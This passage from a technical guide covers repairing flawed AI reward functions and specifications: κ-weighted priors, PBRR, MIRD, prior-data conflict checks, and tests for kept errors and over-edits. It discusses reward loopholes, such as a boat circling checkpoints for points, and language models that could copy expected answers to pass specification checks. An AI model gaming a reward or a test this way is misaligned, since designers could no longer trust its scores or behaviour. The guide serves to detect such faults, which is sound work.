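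The same bad draft helps at every n if it is given the weight of a quarter of a correction. In general, the best choice is κ = s²/δ², which gives an error of s²/(κ + n), as if the designer had supplied κ extra corrections. Any κ below twice that value also helps, however many corrections there are. Even a poor draft is therefore worth using, and it does harm only when it is given too much weight.

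The best κ doesn't depend on n, so a designer who knew how far off her draft was would have no reason to lower κ as corrections arrive. The draft's share of the estimate, κ/(κ + n), shrinks anyway. Lowering κ protects against having set it too high. With κ = 4/n, the draft that is off by 2 stops making the estimate worse at the eighth correction. But κ is still 4 at the first correction, and after three the error is still 62% higher than it would be without the draft, so fading can't replace a sensible starting value.

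Programs often average the misfit over the corrections instead of summing it. If λ is also kept fixed, κ grows in proportion to n, and the draft's influence no longer fades naturally as corrections accumulate.

### How much a preference counts for

A preference is less direct evidence of a feature's weight than a reading of that weight. Under the Bradley–Terry model, if two runs differ by x units of the feature and the person prefers the first with probability p, the answer is about as informative as a reading with variance 1/(x²p(1 − p)). For x = 1, that variance is 4 when the person is equally likely to prefer either run and 101 when they have a 99% chance of preferring one of them. A designer who labels obvious cases may therefore give many preferences that together provide less information than one reading.

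A preference also constrains only a combination of weights. The boat designer's preference for finishing over the 20-checkpoint loop constrains only F − 15C, so no number of answers about that pair can determine F and C separately. The draft determines whatever the preferences leave open, even when κ is tiny.

The number of labels is also misleading when the compared pairs share runs. The 361 labels that PBRR collects per round on the tomato grid compare only 38 runs, so misjudging one run can affect 19 labels. If each label counts separately, they easily outweigh a κ of 4, but they may contain much less independent evidence than their number suggests.

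### How PBRR's penalties fade

PBRR penalises corrections to runs that the draft ranked correctly and to preferred runs that it ranked wrongly. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues set both penalty weights to:

$$\lambda_1=\lambda_2=\frac{10}{|D_{\text{right}}|}$$

The set D_right of pairs that the original draft ranks correctly never shrinks, so the weights can only fall. If the draft ranks 100 pairs correctly in the first round and another 100 in the second, each weight drops from 0.1 to 0.05. The misfit, which PBRR adds up over all pairs, roughly doubles, so the penalties matter about a quarter as much relative to the misfit. With constant weights, they would matter about half as much.

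Fading the penalties lets PBRR raise rewards that the draft set too low, but under this schedule the penalties fade faster the more preferences the draft agrees with. Under the one-weight model, more agreement should make them fade more slowly, because agreement is evidence that δ is small. The formula also divides by zero if the draft ranks no pair correctly. A schedule based on the total number of pairs would avoid both problems, though nobody has tested whether it would work better.

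### What PBRR's theorems guarantee

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, the repaired reward leads to a policy at least as good as the reference policy. Their Theorem 4.3 uses the regret of a run, which adds up how much expected return each action gives up compared with the best action available at that step. It assumes the following:

- People always prefer the run with less regret under the intention and make no mistakes, and PBRR fits its reward with the same model of preferences.
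- The comparisons cover every run that either policy could produce, and a person labels every pair.
- The repaired reward agrees with every label.
- The penalty weights shrink to zero as the rounds continue.
- PBRR compares only the agent with the reference policy and skips its optional exploration step.
- All runs begin in the same state, which involves no loss of generality.

Let πₜ be the best policy for the repaired reward in round t, and J the expected return under the intention. If πₜ is the same as in the round before, then:

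$$J(\pi_t)\ge J(\pi_{\text{ref}})$$

Since πₜ is optimal for the repaired reward, its runs have zero regret under that reward, and no reference run can have less. The policy hasn't changed, so people compared exactly these runs in the previous round, and the repaired reward matches their answers. Every run of the agent therefore has no more regret under the intention than any run of the reference policy. Averaging over runs proves the result.

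The theorem guarantees only that performance is no worse than the reference policy's, so the repair may not have recovered the designer's intention. In the small example, PBRR settles on an action that is better than the reference policy's but not the best, so the theorem holds even though the error remains. The proof also doesn't use the draft. A reward learned from scratch would have the same guarantee under the same conditions, so the theorem gives no reason to stay close to the draft.

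The experiments used fading penalties and no extra exploration, as the theorem assumes, but they didn't meet its conditions on feedback. A program sampled noisy labels from differences in return and compared only some of the possible runs. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues acknowledge that people may not judge whole runs by regret.

Two further theorems show that total regret over T rounds grows no faster than √T, up to logarithmic factors, so the average regret per round falls towards zero. These bounds require returns that are linear in known features and preferences that follow the Bradley–Terry model. They also require the optional exploration step, which the four main experiments omitted, so they don't cover those experiments.

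A separate check did include it, on three random environments with six states and three actions each. Over 50,000 rounds, regret grew more slowly than √T in the second half of training. The researchers had to set the method's confidence far higher than the theorem allows, because at the theorem's setting it would not have ruled out any policy in a feasible number of rounds. The bound is also the same, up to constants, as that of an earlier method that learns from preferences without a draft, so it gives no evidence that a draft reduces the number of preferences needed.

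### When the draft and the corrections conflict

Multiplying likelihoods works badly when one source rests on a false model. For example, one baseline that Krasheninnikov and colleagues test treats two reward functions as copies of the true one with added noise, which has a standard deviation of 1 in each. For each weight, the baseline gives a normal distribution centred halfway between the two inputs, with a standard deviation of 0.71, however far apart the inputs are.

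If the draft gives lava a weight of 0 and a reward fitted to the corrections gives it −6, this method puts the weight at about −3, more than four standard deviations from either input. The disagreement should make the estimate less certain, but combining the sources makes it more certain, even though neither source supports it.

Krasheninnikov and colleagues set out four desiderata for the broader distribution they prefer:

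- It should include every reward that takes each weight from one input or the other, in case errors affect weights independently.
- It should include intermediate trade-offs. If Alice asks for the shortest flight but usually buys the cheapest, an assistant should consider that she might want a flight of middling price and length.
- It should be informative about behaviour. If both inputs lead to the same behaviour, most rewards in the distribution should lead to it too.
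- It should be balanced, so that the behaviour each input favours appears about equally often.

Their algorithm, Multitask Inverse Reward Design (MIRD), mixes behaviour instead of weights. To apply it to repair, one input would be the draft and the other a reward learned from the corrections alone. MIRD draws one sample as follows:

1. Pick a random share b between 0 and 1.
2. Simulate a set of runs in which a share b comes from an agent that follows the first reward and the rest from an agent that follows the second.
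3. Use inverse reinforcement learning to find a single reward that explains the whole set.

Repeating this with new values of b gives a distribution over rewards, each of which leads to average feature totals between those of the two inputs. For example, if both inputs make a robot spend four steps on grass, every sample does too. So no sample leads to a lower expected return under the true reward than the worse of the two inputs.

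That floor is low when repairing a specification, because the worse input may be the draft that caused the problem. If the boat's draft is one input, some of MIRD's rewards will make the boat circle almost all the time. MIRD is therefore better suited to conflicts where either source could be right than to ones where the designer has already rejected the draft's behaviour.

MIRD satisfies the last two desiderata but not the first two. A variant called MIRD-IF also simulates agents that follow every mixture of the inputs' weights. MIRD-IF satisfies the first two desiderata and the balance condition, but it is less informative. It also takes a lot of computation as disagreements increase, since two rewards that disagree on 20 weights have over a million such mixtures.

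Krasheninnikov and colleagues tested the trade-off in a small cooking world. The agent can turn flour into pasta, or into dough and then into cake or toast, and it can't undo any step. One input reward function gives 3 for cake, the other gives 3 for toast, and both give 1 for pasta. The agent avoids actions that would stop it from pursuing rewards that are still plausible.

With MIRD, the agent makes dough, because neither input would lead it to make pasta. With MIRD-IF, it leaves the flour alone, because one mixture takes the zero for cake from one input and the zero for toast from the other, which makes pasta the best dish. If the inputs are right about behaviour, MIRD-IF is too cautious and does nothing useful, but if each input has one inflated weight, MIRD uses up flour that the designer wanted for pasta. The experiment can't show which method is better, because that depends on how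 the inputs went wrong.

Too much caution can also stop an agent from taking an uncontroversial action. In another test, one input gave cake a value of 1 and the other gave it about 0.1. The normal-distribution baseline still left a probability of about 22% that cake was bad, so the agent didn't make it. All the other methods made the cake. When the inputs favoured different dishes, one much more strongly than the other, MIRD and MIRD-IF were the least likely to choose the dish with the larger value, though they sometimes did nothing. These results come from one toy world with five random seeds, and none of the tests included a person who could answer questions.

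### Choosing κ from past drafts

A team that has repaired similar drafts before can estimate how far off such drafts usually are. If the past errors were δ₁ to δₘ, the κ with the lowest average error is s² divided by the mean of the squared δs. The team can estimate s² by asking the designer the same question more than once.

Medical statisticians face a similar choice when they use old trials to reduce the number of patients who receive a placebo in a new one. In *Applying Meta-Analytic-Predictive Priors with the R Bayesian evidence synthesis tools*, Weber, Li and colleagues (2019) describe a method that discounts old results more heavily the more they vary from trial to trial. In their main example, eight trials with more than 500 patients produced a prior with only as much information as 43 patients would provide. Past drafts deserve a similar discount if the tasks differed.

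One bad draft can dominate the average. Suppose five past drafts had errors of 0.2, −0.5, 0.1, 0.3 and 2, with s² = 1. The formula gives κ ≈ 1.1, but without the last draft it would give about 10. Neither value suits both the four good drafts and the bad one.

For this situation, Weber and colleagues recommend a mixture of two priors. A narrow prior based on the old information has weight 1 − w, and a much broader one has weight w, the probability that the old information is irrelevant. Here w could be 0.2, if one draft in five is bad. With κ = 10 for the narrow prior and a standard deviation of 2 for the broad one, four corrections that average 0.5 away from the draft lower the probability that it is irrelevant from 20% to 9%. If they average 2 away, that probability rises to 93%, and the draft loses nearly all its influence without anyone changing a setting.

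Teams without past drafts can choose κ by holding out one correction at a time. They fit the repair to the other corrections with κ set to 0, 1, 4 and 16, and check which value best predicts the one held out. With only five corrections, this can reveal a badly wrong κ but can't fine-tune it. Labels from the same run should be held out together, because otherwise the repair is tested on a run it was partly fitted to.

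When in doubt, a lower κ is safer. Suppose the best κ is 1 and there are four corrections, with s² = 1. The error is 0.25 without the draft and 0.20 with the best κ. Setting κ four times too low still gives 0.22, but setting it four times too high gives 0.31, which is worse than not using the draft.

### Weakening one term at a time

A draft is rarely wrong everywhere, so each term should have its own κ. It should be high for a weight that the designer tested in several environments and very low for a weight left at zero because she never considered the feature.

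The corrections can also show which terms need a weaker prior. If κ is right for a term, the gap between the draft and the average correction should have variance s²(1/n + 1/κ). With κ = 4 and three corrections, a gap of at least 0.8s would occur by chance about 30% of the time, and a gap of at least 2s about 0.9% of the time.

Nott, Wang and colleagues (2016) generalise this check to other models in *Checking for prior-data conflict using prior to posterior divergences*. They measure how much the data changed the distribution over the parameters, then calculate the probability, under the prior, of a change at least that large. Their method can also check parts of a prior separately. In a worked example from *Optimal Robustness Results for Some Bayesian Procedures* (2015), the prior has mean 0.5 and variance 1, but 20 observations average 4.09. The probability of a gap this large is 0.0005.

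After a failed check, *Elicitation, measuring bias, checking for prior-data conflict and inference* (2017) recommends replacing the prior with a weaker one, which here means lowering κ for that term. A heavy-tailed prior does this automatically, because its pull eventually fades as the evidence moves away from it, while the pull of a normal prior keeps growing. *Robustness against conflicting prior information in regression* (Gagnon, 2021) gives each coefficient its own prior, so that a conflict over one doesn't weaken the others.

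The difference is large in an example with two weights, four corrections per weight, s² = 1 and κ = 4. The heavy-tailed prior is a Student's t-distribution with 4 degrees of freedom and a matching scale.

| Weight | Draft | Average correction | Normal prior | Heavy-tailed prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grass | −3 | −3.2 | −3.1 | −3.1 |
| Lava | 0 | −6 | −3.0 | −5.8 |

Lowering κ for both weights would bring the lava weight to −5.8 only when κ reached about 0.14. The draft would then do almost nothing to steady the estimate of the grass weight.

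A heavy-tailed prior does not always yield to the data. Gagnon distinguishes a prior that is far off but moderately confident from one that is closer but extremely confident. A Student prior largely gives way in the first case. In the second, it concentrates almost entirely at the draft's value as confidence grows, and only a prior whose tails never fall off resolves the conflict. Gagnon also assumes that the data are trustworthy. If a designer keeps making the same labelling mistake, this method would discard the correct part of her draft.

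### When to abandon the draft

Before blaming the draft, a designer can first check whether any reward in the chosen form fits the corrections. *Using prior expansions for prior-data conflict checking* (2019) recommends checking the model of the data before the prior, because a poor model leads to unsound conclusions under any prior. Here, that means fitting the corrections with κ = 0. If the fit is still bad, the labels may contradict each other, or the reward may lack a feature such as whether the boat has already passed a checkpoint.

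| Sign | Likely cause | Response |
|---|---|---|
| The corrections fit badly even with κ = 0 | Contradictory labels or a missing feature | Fix those first, since dropping the draft won't help |
| A few terms fail the conflict check | Forgotten or badly set terms | Lower κ for those terms only |
| New corrections keep moving one term the same way | κ is too high for that term | Lower it and refit |
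| Most of the tested terms fail | The draft is a poor guide overall | Abandon it |
| κ = 0 predicts held-out corrections best, even after weakening the failed terms | The rest of the draft isn't helping either | Abandon it |

A workable rule is to abandon the draft when either of the last two signs appears and κ = 0 fits the corrections well. The designer should then learn a reward from scratch and expect to supply many more preferences.

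A draft that ranks half of the pairs wrongly is no better than a coin toss, but one that ranks nearly every pair wrongly is informative if a method can learn to reverse it, as the residual method did on the button-pressing task. Repairs should no longer stay close to such a draft, though it can still serve as an input to the learned reward.

Held-out corrections cover only behaviour that somebody watched. If no run went near lava, a penalty for entering lava does not help predict them, so κ = 0 can score best even when the draft is the only record that entering lava is prohibited. Before discarding a draft, the designer should review the terms that no correction has tested and keep the ones she meant.

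## Testing a repair for kept errors and over-edits

A repair that is consistent with every correction can still contain kept errors and over-edits. No single test finds them all, so the designer should know what each test misses.

### Score the repair on withheld corrections

The designer sets some corrections aside, repairs the draft with the rest, and then checks both the draft and the repair against the ones she set aside. Comparing the two results helps to separate the failures:

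| | Repair is right | Repair is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| **Draft is right** | Good behaviour preserved | Over-edit |
| **Draft is wrong** | Mistake fixed | Kept error, or an edit too narrow to fix it |

The arm's repair, φ₀ ∧ X F blue, fits six labels. It would be in the bottom right cell if the designer had withheld a run that waits one step and then visits blue before green.

Passing a few corrections is weak evidence that a repair works. A repair that passes five independent corrections could still be wrong on up to 45% of similar runs, at 95% confidence. It would have to pass 59 in a row to bring that limit below 5%.

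If the withheld corrections are all good traces, a formula that accepts everything will pass. An over-edit may also pass if the withheld corrections resemble those used for the repair, so the designer should withhold whole kinds of behaviour where she can. For example, she could withhold loops of a different length, since in the boat example, the smallest edit fails on a slightly longer loop.

This test can't reveal mistakes in situations nobody labelled, or mistakes that the designer makes in all her labels.

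### Evidence from program repair

Software engineers have studied the same problem in tools that change a faulty program until it passes a set of tests. A patch that passes those tests can still leave part of the original bug in place, like a kept error, or break something that used to work, like an over-edit.

In *Is the Cure Worse Than the Disease?*, Smith, Barr and colleagues (2015) point out that earlier evaluations judged patches with the same tests that had guided the repair. For their own evaluation, they used student programs from an introductory course, where each assignment has two independent test suites, one written by an instructor and one generated by a program to cover every branch of a correct solution. One suite can guide the repair while the other measures how well the patch generalises.

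Smith and colleagues found that the tools were as likely to break tests as to fix them when a program already passed most tests. The same could happen to a nearly correct draft, because it has few mistakes to fix and a lot of good behaviour to lose. The tools did no worse than novice programmers, whose patches also overfitted.

More tests can catch many bad patches. Yang (2017) describes Opad, a tool that generates extra tests and rejects a patch if it causes crashes or memory errors. On 45 bugs from seven large systems, Opad rejected 321 of 427 overfitted patches (75.2%). Up to 40% of the generated tests might have helped further if Opad had a better way of detecting wrong results.

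That last limit is more serious for task specifications. A crash is wrong in almost any program, so Opad can detect one without asking anyone. A computer can also detect a few comparable faults in a formula, such as accepting no traces or accepting all of them. But whether an arm may visit blue before green depends on what the designer wants, so each new test usually needs a new label from her.

Rewards also differ from programs because an agent trains on them, so a repaired reward can do well on withheld runs but badly in training. Formulas are more like programs because a labelled trace works much like a test case.

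These results don't compare small patches with large ones, so they don't show that the smallest repair generalises best.

### Specifications repaired from failing traces

In *Executable JavaScript as a Checkable Specification Language* (Dubray, 2026), language models use a method called JS-SAM to write specifications of existing software as JavaScript programs. Dubray then checks the specifications against recordings of the real system. Each recorded step consists of a state, an action and the next state, and a specification passes if it produces the same next state from the recorded state and action.

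The simpler system is a spinlock, which makes one thread of a program wait while another holds the lock. Four Claude models each wrote one specification, saw the recorded steps it got wrong, and rewrote it once. The harder system is etcd's implementation of Raft, a protocol that keeps several servers in agreement. For this system, each model wrote five specifications and had one chance to repair each. None of the 20 passed every check before repair.

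| Model | Spinlock steps right before repair | Spinlock steps right after repair | Raft specifications that passed every check after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.8 | 25 of 28 | 28 of 28 | 2 of 5 |
| Fable 5 | 14 of 28 | 28 of 28 | 4 of 5 |
| Sonnet 4.6 | 14 of 28 | 17 of 28 | 0 of 5 |
| Haiku 4.5 | 6 of 28 | 6 of 28 | 0 of 5 |

A model could get a perfect spinlock score by copying the expected answers into its specification. To check for this, Dubray repeated the repairs and tested the new specifications on cases missing from the recordings. The 28 recorded steps cover only 8 distinct combinations of state and action, which leaves 10 unseen. Every repaired specification passed all 10. Sonnet 4.6 also scored 28 out of 28 this time, so a single repair attempt is a poor measure of what it can do.

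However, the correct result in all 10 unseen cases is that nothing changes, as when a thread tries to take a lock that another thread holds. A specification in which nothing ever changes would pass them all. It would also get 6 of the 28 recorded steps right, the same score as Haiku 4.5. Dubray acknowledges this weakness in the test and relies more on reading the repaired code, which contained no copied answers. A designer can check for the same weakness by scoring a trivial specification on her withheld corrections before she trusts the repair's score.

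Another check shows why bad examples are necessary. Dubray wrote a deliberately permissive specification that let any thread become the holder whenever a thread acquired the lock. It allowed the recorded result in all 28 steps, but passed only 11 of them when it also had to rule out every other result.

General safety rules don't fill this gap. A spinlock specification in which the lock never reopens passed all three safety checks, partly because two threads can't hold the lock at once if a second thread can never acquire it. Similarly, an arm that never moves can satisfy G ¬red.

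The Raft repairs are stronger evidence of over-editing. Three of Sonnet 4.6's five rewrites fixed the failures given in the prompt but broke much of what had worked. One fell from 95 correct steps out of 97 to 59, and another from 95 to 47. Anyone who rechecked only the original failures would have counted these repairs as successes. The models could rewrite the whole specification, so the results are a reason to limit which parts a repair may change, although Dubray didn't test such a limit.

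Checking a specification against recorded steps also misses errors in situations that were never recorded. Before repair, four of Fable 5's five Raft specifications matched all 97 recorded steps but broke a safety rule on an input that no recording contained.

Dubray cautions that all the models came from one company, that the Raft experiment allowed only one round of repair, and that its recordings included no crashes. Dubray also invented the programming pattern behind JS-SAM and calls for independent replication. Task specifications differ further because they must match a designer's intention, which cannot be checked against a recording, whereas existing software determines the correct next state.

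### Retrain with new seeds and for longer

To find behaviour that nobody has seen yet, the designer can train fresh agents on the repaired reward and watch what they do.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues ran this test on PBRR's repaired rewards for the traffic, pandemic and insulin tasks because McKinney and colleagues had found in 2023 that rewards learned from feedback can fail to train new policies from a different seed. They used the repaired rewards to train new policies with different seeds, and trained them for longer than PBRR had. During repair, PBRR had trained each policy for 100 iterations on the traffic and pandemic tasks and 150 on the insulin task.

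The new policies came close to the best possible performance on all three tasks. With longer training, performance stayed the same or improved on the traffic and pandemic tasks. On the insulin task, it eventually got worse when training ran much longer than it had during the repair. Appendix K.2 shows the results as curves averaged over three seeds, without scores, so the size of the decline is hard to state exactly.

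Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues recommend training a new policy for the same number of steps used during the repair. This is sensible advice for using the reward, but it doesn't fix whatever went wrong. It makes training length an unwritten part of the specification, so someone who reuses the reward without knowing this may train for too long.

The researchers could see the decline because they had the true reward. A designer who lacks it can save the agent at several points in training and compare early runs with late ones, without knowing which is which. If she prefers the early run in 9 of 10 pairs, chance is an unlikely explanation, because she would prefer it in 9 or more pairs only about 1% of the time if the two were equally good.

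She should then check the score under the repaired reward. If the score kept rising while the behaviour got worse, the reward still has a loophole. If the score fell too, the training algorithm is the more likely cause, and changing the reward may not help.

Three seeds are often too few to reveal a rare loophole. If the loophole appears in one training run in five, there is a 51% chance that it won't appear in any of three runs, and an 11% chance that it won't appear in any of ten. The new agents should also start from the same kind of weights as the final agent. An agent that starts from random weights may explore quite differently from one that starts from the reference policy's weights, as PBRR's policies did on these three tasks.

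Retraining the agent on the repaired reward can reveal both kept errors and over-edits if the agent learns the behaviour they overrate. It tends to miss harmful behaviour that the reward overrates but still scores below an alternative, though the agent might choose that behaviour in a new environment. It also misses good behaviour that the reward wrongly discourages, because the agent never shows it.

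If the specification is a formula, a solver can provide some of the same evidence without training a policy. The designer can use the solver to generate a varied sample of runs that satisfy the repaired formula and look for any she would reject.

### Ask about runs on which close repairs disagree

Methods that return only the closest repair don't show how many others were nearly as close. The designer can instead ask for the five or ten closest repairs, find a run that those repairs score differently, and label it. If each label rules out half of the remaining repairs, three labels are enough to choose among eight.

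A solver can compare two formulas φ₁ and φ₂ by looking for a trace that satisfies φ₁ ∧ ¬φ₂, and then for one that satisfies φ₂ ∧ ¬φ₁. If neither exists, the formulas are equivalent. To compare rewards, the designer can train an agent on each candidate, collect the runs, and score every run under all the candidates.

Suppose that in the boat's shorter race, one of these agents circles for a while and passes 12 checkpoints in total before it finishes. The designer prefers the boat that goes straight to the finish.

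| Candidate repair | Straight to the finish | Circling, then finishing | Probability of her answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest L2 edit | 13.04 | 17.25 | 0.015 |
| Finish pays 16 | 21 | 28 | 0.001 |
| Pay nothing for repeated checkpoints | 15 | 15 | 0.5 |

If the three candidates were equally likely beforehand, her answer raises the probability of the last one to 97%. That candidate is the best of the three, but it gives the two runs equal reward, so it doesn't fully express her preference and still needs a reward for finishing quickly.

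The main weakness of this test is that close repairs tend to inherit the same mistakes. For example, if every candidate for the arm contains G ¬red, they will all reject any run through red, so no disagreement will prompt anyone to ask whether the ban is right.

The designer can avoid this by adding candidates that each leave out one untested part of the draft. Without G ¬red, the arm's repair φ₀ ∧ F blue becomes F green ∧ F blue, which accepts (green, red, blue, –). If she labels this trace bad, she confirms the ban on red, and if she labels it good, she finds a kept error. For a reward, she can similarly change one untested weight and train another agent. If the new agent behaves the same way, that weight probably doesn't need a question yet.

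### Show the designer what changed

Before she accepts a repair, the designer should see both the edit and its effects. For a formula, two solver queries find the effects:

- φ ∧ ¬φ₀ gives behaviour that the repair φ newly accepts.
- φ₀ ∧ ¬φ gives behaviour that it newly rejects.

After two labels, the arm's repair is φ₀ U blue. For this repair, the first query can return the forbidden run (blue, red), and the second can return the acceptable run (green, –, blue, –). Either run would reveal an over-edit that she could easily miss in the formula.

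To check a reward, she can look at the runs whose ranking has changed and the steps where the correction term g is largest. If g lowers the reward throughout the lagoon instead of only for repeated checkpoints, these will include some where the boat is just following the course.

This review is good at finding over-edits but can't find a mistake that the draft and the repair share. For instance, φ₀ ∧ X F blue newly rejects only runs that never visit blue after the first step. She would agree with all those changes, but the comparison wouldn't show her the runs that wait a step and then visit blue before green, because both formulas accept them.

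### Ask what the reward depends on

A reward can be right for the wrong reason on every run the designer saw. *Explanation-Guided Reward Alignment* (Mahmud, Saisubramanian and Zilberstein, 2023) gives the example of a car that learns from drivers who stop for people walking dogs. The data never include a dog alone, so a reward for stopping only when a person is present fits the data just as well as a reward for stopping for people or dogs.

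The REVEALE system learns a reward from ranked runs and then explains the reward at particular states from those runs. Each explanation gives the reward's value and how much each feature contributes to it. If "dog" has a low weight in a scene with a person and a dog, the tester can see that the car may not stop for a dog alone. If she rejects the explanation, REVEALE shows her one from another plausible reward, and she chooses the better of the two. REVEALE then updates the reward and repeats the check.

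Mahmud and colleagues compared three kinds of explanation in five small simulated tasks, with 60 random seeds. The results below cover two of them, along with learning from ranked runs alone. A gradient shows whether more of a feature would raise or lower the reward, and by how much. A saliency map, as they define it, shows only the size of that effect. The numbers are average true rewards in test environments that differed from the training ones.

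| Task | Ranked runs only | With gradients | With saliency maps | Best possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Avoid water in new places | −6.33 | 2.00 | 2.00 | 2.00 |
| Stop for people and dogs | −4.19 | −2.01 | −15.6 | −2.00 |
| Avoid lava, absent in training | −7.72 | −2.50 | −5.50 | −2.50 |
| Choose a safe, comfortable route | −6.20 | −4.41 | −4.51 | −3.58 |
| Collect coins and avoid enemies | 0.00 | 29.11 | 28.57 | 29.34 |

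Gradients helped in every task. Saliency maps made results on the dog task much worse because they showed that dogs mattered but not whether their effect should be positive or negative. Designers should therefore avoid explanations that leave out the sign of an effect.

Collecting more ranked runs didn't solve the problem. Accuracy stopped improving after 128 runs for rewards that were weighted sums of features, and after 1,024 for neural networks, because the extra runs contained no new situations.

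In theory, each choice between two random explanations rules out half of the remaining weighted-sum rewards on average, so seven choices should rule out about 99%. Mahmud and colleagues acknowledge that real explanations aren't random, and their experiments needed 64 choices to reach the highest accuracy for weighted-sum rewards and 256 for neural networks. They report no trial with human testers, who might struggle to judge feature weights or might answer inconsistently.

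REVEALE learns its reward without a draft, but a designer can question a repaired reward in the same way. For the boat's smallest L2 edit, an explanation at a repeated checkpoint would show that the boat still earns 0.60 for passing it. The designer could spot this kept error without finding a longer loop.

Explanations work best when the reader understands the features. An explanation can't show that the reward lacks a necessary feature unless the reader notices that it is missing. When the reward is a neural network, a gradient describes only the effect of small changes around one state, so the reward may behave differently elsewhere.

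### From symptom to next action

| Symptom | Likely cause | Next action |
|---|---|---|
| The repair fails withheld corrections that the draft got right | Over-edit | Freeze or penalise changes to the parts that worked, then refit |
| The repair and the draft fail the same withheld corrections | Kept error, or an edit that is too narrow | Add those corrections and weaken the prior on the terms involved |
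| A trivial specification passes the withheld corrections too | The test is too easy | Label harder runs, both good and bad |
| The repaired reward rises during longer training while the behaviour gets worse | A loophole remains | Compare late runs with earlier ones and repair again |
| The repaired reward and the behaviour both get worse | A training problem | Adjust the training before editing the reward |
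| Agents from different seeds behave very differently | The reward barely separates the behaviours, or training is unstable | Check the scores, then ask which behaviour the designer prefers |
| Close repairs disagree about a plausible run | The corrections leave the choice open | Ask the designer to label that run |
| Every close repair accepts a run that the designer rejects | A shared mistake or a missing feature | Change the shared parts one at a time, then add a feature if none of the changes works |
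| The repair changes behaviour unrelated to any correction | Over-edit | Label an example and choose another repair |
| The reward depends on a feature that shouldn't matter | Two features always occurred together in the data | Compare explanations, or label runs where only one of them occurs |
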